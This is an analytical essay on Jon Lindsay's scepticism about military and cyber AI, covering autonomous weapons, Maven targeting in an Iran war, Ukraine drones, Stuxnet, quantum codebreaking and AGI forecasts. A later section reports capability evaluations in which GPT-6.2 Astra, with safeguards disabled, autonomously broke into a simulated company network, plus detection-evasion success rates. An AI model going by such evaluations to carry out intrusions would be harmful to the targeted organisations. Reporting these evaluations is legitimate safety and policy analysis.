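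Lindsay applied a similar argument to Gaza in an article that Georgia Tech (2026) republished. Israel used a system called Lavender to support its targeting there. He thinks Israel's permissive rules on when to attack probably contributed more to civilian deaths than excessive trust in the software.

A supporter of autonomous weapons could answer that soldiers' anger is a good reason to use machines. Lindsay points out that people still write the targeting instructions and decide when to use the weapon. A machine would therefore not prevent cruelty that a commander orders, but it might prevent a killing that an enraged soldier commits against orders, which is closer to what Achilles does.

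### What Lindsay says about autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Lindsay wrote in 2023 that armed forces could connect automated recognition to an automated decision to kill, and that to some extent they were already doing so. In his 2026 article, he traces weapons with some autonomy back to nineteenth-century naval mines. But he says entire armies of autonomous robots "may be simply impossible" because of the problems with data and judgment.

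Many proposals for controlling these weapons would keep a human "in the loop", usually meaning that a person approves each attack. Lindsay thinks this is too simple, because military software consists of many nested loops. One person may choose the training data while others update the map, set the rules for attacking and repair the connection. The person who approves the strike may control very little of this, and the others would still be involved if that person were removed.

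Lindsay advises military organisations to prepare their personnel to intervene when AI fails, to adapt and repair it, and to keep discussing what it should predict. He does not propose a ban, a treaty or a rule that a person must approve every shot, but he agrees with campaigners that civilian casualties and meaningful human control are serious problems.

### Whether speed will push people out

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He fears that competition could push armies to remove people from combat decisions even if none of them wants to. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, he began with the air defences of warships, which have had automatic modes since at least the 1980s because missiles can arrive too fast for a crew to respond. He expects this kind of fighting to spread over several decades,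 until swarms of thousands of drones face each other along a whole front. Commanders would then be like coaches on the sidelines, who can change the general instructions but cannot intervene in play.

Scharre compares this with high-frequency trading, in which algorithms have set off sudden market crashes. Exchanges can suspend trading when that happens, but nobody can halt a war in the same way. In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), published by CNAS, the think tank where he works, he adds that as AI analyses more intelligence and chooses more targets, people will be unable to supervise everything and will have to trust it.

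Scharre agrees with Lindsay on a good deal, including that using a technology well matters more than having it first. His own example of bad data is VRYAN, a system the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to warn of an American surprise attack. KGB agents filled it with bogus reports because their superiors rewarded them for reporting.

Lindsay and Scharre differ on how much an army can gain from decisions that are fast but often wrong. Scharre has the better case for shooting down missiles or drones, since the targets are fairly regular and delay is fatal. Lindsay has the better case for choosing what to bomb over several months, because the enemy has time to adapt and speed doesn't make up for a wrong choice. People could therefore lose control of individual engagements while their decisions about the wider campaign become more important.

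### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a hard test of both views because Russia and Ukraine each have strong reasons to automate and to defeat the other's automation. Scharre said in 2025 that tens of thousands of drones were operating at the front, but that people controlled most of them remotely and the drones did not really cooperate with one another. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports substantial progress in partial autonomy, but describes full autonomy as still an aspiration and human oversight as critical in decisions to attack.

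The reasons fit Lindsay's account of data. A Ukrainian developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. GZERO Media carried an account of software that classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the people who saw the mistake decided not to delegate the final decision, more for safety than ethics.

The effect on the war also looks more like Lindsay's prediction than the fast victories enthusiasts expect. Scharre says drones have helped keep the front static because each side can see the other gathering forces for an attack. However, Lindsay had expected delay to come from enemies confusing an army's AI, and here it comes partly from sensors that work well. At sea, Ukraine largely neutralised Russia's Black Sea fleet by using small drone boats costing a few tens of millions of dollars to sink or damage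 warships worth hundreds of millions.

Jamming is harder to reconcile with his theory. Lindsay and Goldfarb expected enemy interference to make people more necessary, but jamming the link between a drone and its pilot gives the drone's designers a reason to let it find the target alone. Lindsay notes in his 2026 article that some drones in Ukraine use AI for this purpose. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) includes an unconfirmed report that drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a Ukrainian test around mid-2024.

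Human control may also weaken without anyone deciding to end it. The Cipher Brief warns that safeguards can become nominal when there are more targets than an operator can review.

### Maven and the war on Iran

The war on Iran tested decision support more than autonomous weapons. The Maven Smart System came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts that Google left the project in 2018 after employee protests and the data company Palantir became the main industry partner. Maven identifies possible targets from satellite and other intelligence data, and Anthropic's language model Claude has helped planners sort the information and set priorities.

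With Maven's help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, and the total reached 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. In his March 2026 article on the war, which Georgia Tech republished, Lindsay called the American way of fighting impressive and credited it to decades of trial and error and to the many people who keep the data and software working. He thought the war showed AI making people more important.

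The campaign's early speed did not bring a decisive result. By July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Lindsay similarly argues that armed forces measure their own performance when political goals are unclear.

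The war provides less evidence about his theory of resolve. Iran did prolong the fighting, but a weaker state has reason to hold out against any kind of air power. The United States also risked its own people. After it lost an F-15E over Iran in April, it used 155 aircraft to rescue the two crew members, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) puts the number of children at 123. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. According to Outlook India, Pentagon investigators found that stale satellite imagery also contributed.

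The data problem was ordinary. American maps did not show that a building on a former military site had long been a school, according to a preliminary military assessment cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In March, officials told The New York Times that human error was more likely to be the cause than new technology. Lindsay wrote the same month that the strike could have resulted from an intelligence failure, and compared it with the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

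Outdated records can get people killed without any AI, as they did in Belgrade. Maven may have left less time to catch the error. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked in parallel, so each target got longer than that, but Feldstein says the time for review was exceedingly small. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the main risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, which Lindsay had also seen happen in Anbar.

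The Minab school strike supports Lindsay's claim that automated targeting needs good data and human judgment, but it counts against the expectation that armies will respond by providing more of both. Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike* summarises a Bloomberg investigation that also blamed a rushed process and drastic cuts to the teams that protect civilians. The Pentagon had made these cuts while its software was producing more targets for the teams to check. After the strike, US Central Command tightened its procedures and began using more AI to verify its intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

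## Lindsay's scepticism tested: cyberwar, quantum codebreaking and general AI, 2013–2026

Lindsay has also argued against predictions of revolution in cyberwar, codebreaking and AI as a whole. He accepts that cyberattacks work and that quantum computers may one day work, but doubts that either will change politics as much as people expect. He is more sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he doubts anyone will build.

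### Stuxnet and the difficulty of sabotage

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel had built to damage the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. It was the first known cyberattack to cause physical damage across a border, and officials in Washington and Europe called it a "game changer". In *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution*, the political scientist Lucas Kello (2013) argued that such weapons were expanding the range of harm between war and peace and endangering strategic stability. People who shared this alarm often claimed that weak actors could now hurt strong ones, that attack was easier than defence, and that anonymous attackers could not be deterred.

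In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Lindsay argued that the case was evidence against all three. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so the attackers had to get the worm inside by other means. They also needed detailed intelligence on the equipment, similar centrifuges to practise on, and code that could change the speed of the machines while showing the operators normal readings. The operation took two governments with large intelligence services, and it seems to have set Iran back only briefly.

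Lindsay concluded that cyberweapons slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. He also thought cyberweapons were most attractive when deterrence was working, because a government that fears open war has a reason to choose a hidden method. He and Kello debated the question in *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014).

### From cyberwar to secret statecraft

Lindsay returned to the case in *Stuxnet Revisited* and his book *Age of Deception*, both from 2025, and criticised his earlier decision to treat it as warfare. He now saw it as intelligence work with a diplomatic purpose. The United States wanted to slow Iran's enrichment, dissuade Israel from starting a war and encourage Iran to negotiate. Even a short delay in enrichment could help with these aims.

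In the book, Lindsay calls this kind of activity secret statecraft, "the use of organized deception for strategic advantage". To succeed, spies and hackers need a clandestine organisation of their own and vulnerable institutions to exploit. The theory resembles the one in his 2020 book, where performance also depends on an organisation and its surroundings.

In his blog post *The Fable of Dolos* (2025), Lindsay argues that technology which helps people share information also helps them deceive one another, but that defenders can use deception too. A hacker who enters a complicated network may make mistakes or walk into a trap. Lindsay therefore denies that attackers have a general advantage, and he thinks AI is unlikely to change this.

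The most detailed criticism comes from Jason Healey (2026), in *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*. Healey, a Columbia University researcher who has twice worked on cybersecurity in the White House, finds the account of Stuxnet persuasive but thinks Lindsay was wrong to extend the theory to all of cybersecurity. The book's main cases involve powerful states and sensitive operations, and Healey compares relying on them to studying the car industry through Rolls-Royce. Most attackers succeed by trying many targets and need little deception.

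Healey's best example is ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Lindsay gives it fewer than 200 words and plays it down because the gang that attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, in 2021 got only $4.4 million. Healey replies that such gangs extorted $602 million from more than 1,800 victims that year and $1.1 billion the next. He attributes the growth to cryptocurrency, which made ransoms easier to collect.

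Healey also asks whether defenders benefit from new technology as soon as attackers do. The gap between the first report of a flaw and its first use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 2.6 days in 2026, but organisations still take 243 days on average to install a fix. Defenders have become much better at noticing intruders, and in 2025 they discovered about 62% of incidents within 30 days. But the fastest quarter of attackers were then removing data within 72 minutes.

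The evidence for state attacks also has problems. Stephen Hoover, a US Air Force officer, points out in a review of *Age of Deception* for Strategic Studies Quarterly that victims underreport attacks and governments keep their operations secret, so Lindsay's claim that cybercrime is more common than cyberwarfare is hard to check. *Stuxnet, revisited (again)*, a 2025 article, argues that Stuxnet, an exceptional operation, still shapes how people think about the strategic value of cyberattacks. Lindsay's theory is most reliable for operations like Stuxnet, but AI may do more to increase the cheap, numerous attacks that he mostly leaves out.

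### A break-in for $168

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. Its staff had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, reviewed the design's security and planted no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute put the median cost at $168.

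The test conditions favoured the model. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

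The result weakens Lindsay's 2013 argument that serious attacks need skill, intelligence and organisation. Anyone with unrestricted access to such a model can now get much of the skill for less than $200. The test provides less evidence about intelligence and organisation. An attacker who can break into an office network may still not know how a particular centrifuge will behave when its speed changes, or what political effect the damage will have.

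With no defenders present, the model also did not have to hide, the ability that matters most in *Age of Deception*. Some evidence suggests that AI has improved less at this. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 evaluation by the security company Irregular, compared an earlier Astra model with its predecessor. Average success on individual tasks rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% in evading detection.

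Data from real attacks are also mixed. Clubic (November 2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, cited figures from the security firm VulnCheck showing that recorded flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the 2025 total. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, which supports Lindsay's view that finding a weakness is only part of an attack. But at that rate, defenders would still have about 1,400 exploited flaws to deal with, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025.

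The war on Iran tested Lindsay's scepticism in a conflict between states. In a 2026 New York Times article, *Iran Is Losing the Cyberwar, Not the Real War*, he called Iran's cyberattacks "underwhelming so far". An Iranian group had wiped data and disabled thousands of devices at Stryker, an American medical technology company, but Iran had not caused serious damage through cyberattacks alone. An analysis from West Point's Modern War Institute also describes the strategic effect as limited, but attributes this partly to restraint, since a spectacular attack could have increased American support for the war. CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* adds that Iran may have lost cyber commanders to Israeli bombing and had too many adversaries for its resources. Lindsay's prediction was right, but the difficulty of cyberattacks may not be the main reason their effect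 was limited.

American and Israeli operations fit Lindsay's 2013 conclusion about strong states better. Lawfare reports that US Cyber Command helped blind Iranian air defences during the 2025 strike on Iran's nuclear facilities, and that cyber operations contributed to the killing of Iran's supreme leader in 2026. Both depended on good intelligence. However, blinding air defences during a bombing raid looks much more like warfare than like the secret statecraft he described in 2025.

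### Quantum codebreaking

Much of the internet's security relies on RSA, an encryption method that works because two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product. A desktop computer would need more than six quadrillion years to factor a product of the size now in use. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to speed up certain calculations, could in principle do it in hours. A spy agency with such a machine could read stored secrets, forge digital signatures and install software on protected networks. After China made progress in quantum technology, one former university president spoke of a new "Sputnik moment".

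Lindsay published two replies in 2020. *Surviving the Quantum Cryptocalypse* argues that this alarm is a self-denying prophecy, because people who believe it will act to stop it from coming true. He compares it to Stanley Baldwin's warning in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". Fear of bombing encouraged Britain to build the air defences that worked in 1940. Cryptographers had similarly begun to develop encryption that a quantum computer could not easily break.

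Whether they finish in time depends on the year a codebreaking machine arrives (*Q*), the year an organisation finishes replacing its encryption (*S*), and the number of years its secrets must last (*L*). New messages are safe if *Q* is later than *S*. Messages sent before the switch are safe only if *Q* is later than *S* + *L*, because an enemy can store them now and decrypt them later. For example, if an organisation finishes switching in 2035 and its secrets must last 20 years, the machine must arrive after 2055 for those secrets to be safe.

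Lindsay thought a codebreaking quantum computer would most likely arrive after both dates, but he took seriously the possibility that some secrets would be exposed. The work of replacing vulnerable encryption has gone roughly as he expected. The US standards agency NIST, which was still evaluating candidates when he wrote, published its first standards in 2024. Britain aims to complete its transition by 2035, according to *Two Clocks*, published by Arqit, a company that sells quantum-safe encryption. The European Union recommends the same final date, and the end of 2030 for high-risk infrastructure. New American national security systems must support the replacements from January 2027.

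But the machine has also become easier to build. In 2020 the best known method needed 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, running for several hours. In May 2025 the Google researcher Craig Gidney estimated that fewer than a million could do the same job in under a week. The reduction came entirely from better methods. Lindsay's forecast still looks reasonable for new messages, but too confident for secrets that have to last for decades.

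His other article, *Demystifying the Quantum Threat* (2020), argues that even a working quantum computer would not necessarily give an intelligence agency an advantage. The agency would still have to sort through a vast number of decrypted messages, recognise the important ones and get them to someone who could use them in time. Organisations can also compensate for weak encryption by being careful, or ruin strong encryption by being careless. Lindsay repeats this argument in a later book chapter, which Georgia Tech quotes.

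An episode he describes in *Surviving the Quantum Cryptocalypse* shows both the strength and the limits of this reasoning. In the 1940s Soviet agents used one-time pads, which are unbreakable if nobody uses the same page twice. Poor organisation led them to reuse some pages, which allowed the US Army to decrypt a small fraction of the messages. That fraction still helped expose the Cambridge spy ring and Soviet agents in the American atomic bomb project, so an agency may not need to read everything to gain a great deal. Language models can now sort through far more text than the human analysts Lindsay had in mind in 2020.

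### "Approximately zero"

Lindsay's essay *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* appeared in November 2025. Eschatology is the study of the end of the world, and "scatology" here refers to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech meant to persuade without regard for truth. The essay responds to predictions that AI will soon improve itself until it surpasses people at everything. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes this happening within a few years and ending in either great prosperity or human extinction.

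Lindsay puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". By AGI he means a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas. But he expects AI to keep outperforming people at many specific tasks and to play an important role in national security. He also uses AI in his own research; his curriculum vitae lists a 2026 book chapter, written with several colleagues, that measures crisis escalation partly with data generated by language models.

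He begins with the incentives behind forecasts about AI. AI companies want investment, and he cites a forecast of $3 trillion in cumulative spending on American data centres by 2029. They may also welcome safety rules that make it harder for smaller rivals to compete. Defence contractors can use the prospect of a Chinese victory in the AI race to sell weapons. In Texas National Security Review's *New Tech, Old Traps*, the Stanford researcher Herb Lin describes a similar problem among officials competing for money, who have to present each new technology as transformational because nobody will fund "a little deal". These incentives are good reasons to examine the forecasts closely, though the forecasts may still be right.

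Lindsay's work on quantum computing also suggests that alarm can be useful. If British leaders had dismissed the threat from bombers in 1932, they would have had less reason to prepare for it. A government that accepted his estimate of AGI would likewise have little reason to plan for AGI.

Lindsay next accuses the forecasters of contradicting themselves. His main target is Henry Kissinger's last book, written with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others. In it they predict both that AI will leave leaders unable to trust their intelligence reports and that machines will kill with little uncertainty. Lindsay invokes the principle of explosion, the rule of logic that anything follows from a contradiction.

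This is the weakest part of the essay. A weapon can hit exactly where someone aims it even when the intelligence behind the aim is wrong, as Lindsay showed with the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Predictions that AI might bring either tyranny or chaos don't contradict each other, because they describe alternative outcomes. A forecast that does contradict itself gives no support to its conclusion, but AGI could still arrive for other reasons.

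Lindsay's central argument comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn". He thinks this is still true of language models. A model can generate an argument that superintelligence is inevitable and then an equally good one that it is nonsense, because it has no commitment to either position. It has no body, no place in a community and nothing to lose.

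This would rule out AGI only if caring were necessary for high cognitive ability. Mathematics now provides strong evidence against that in at least one demanding field, because AI has contributed to major proofs without anyone having to settle whether the systems cared about the results. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. That was half of a famous prize problem. A committee of outside experts, Douglas, Gross and colleagues, accepted the proof in November. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

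Mathematics suits machines unusually well because the goal is precise, a computer can check the answer, and no enemy is trying to change the problem. By Goldfarb and Lindsay's criteria, AI should do well at mathematics long before it can plan a war.

The AI Futures Project expects much broader abilities soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one company, and that speedup may not extend to other kinds of work. But Lindsay needs much more than doubts about their method to justify a probability near zero, especially for a date as late as 2041.

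His definition also makes the estimate less important than it sounds. A system that surpassed every staff officer at planning, intelligence and logistics could transform a headquarters, but it would not count as AGI if it remained worse at one unrelated skill.

### Competence and the right to decide

Lindsay says in his essay that judgment, in the broad sense he had adopted by 2023, remains a human function. That claim covers both the ability to judge and the right to do so. How well a machine can work out what matters in a situation is a separate question from whether anyone should let it decide.

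Some of the best evidence on competence comes from Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). The research group gave six leading models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard the group expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

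These are failures of judgment in Lindsay's sense, and they would be dangerous in an intelligence office. But these weaknesses look as if they could shrink. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard tests. An inability to care would not easily explain such a large gap on its own.

The right to decide does not depend on such scores. A doctor may understand a patient's illness far better than the patient does and still need consent to operate. Likewise, an AI system might predict a war's consequences more accurately than any minister and still have no authority to start one. Ministers answer to voters and courts, and the people they govern bear the losses. Lindsay's point that AI has no "skin in the game" is much stronger as a reason to keep such decisions with people than as evidence about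 what machines will be able to do.

Governments may not act on that reason, and people can keep the right to decide while losing the ability to decide well. Lindsay lists "growing illiteracy of officers and policymakers overdependent on AI" among the ordinary dangers he considers more serious than superintelligence.
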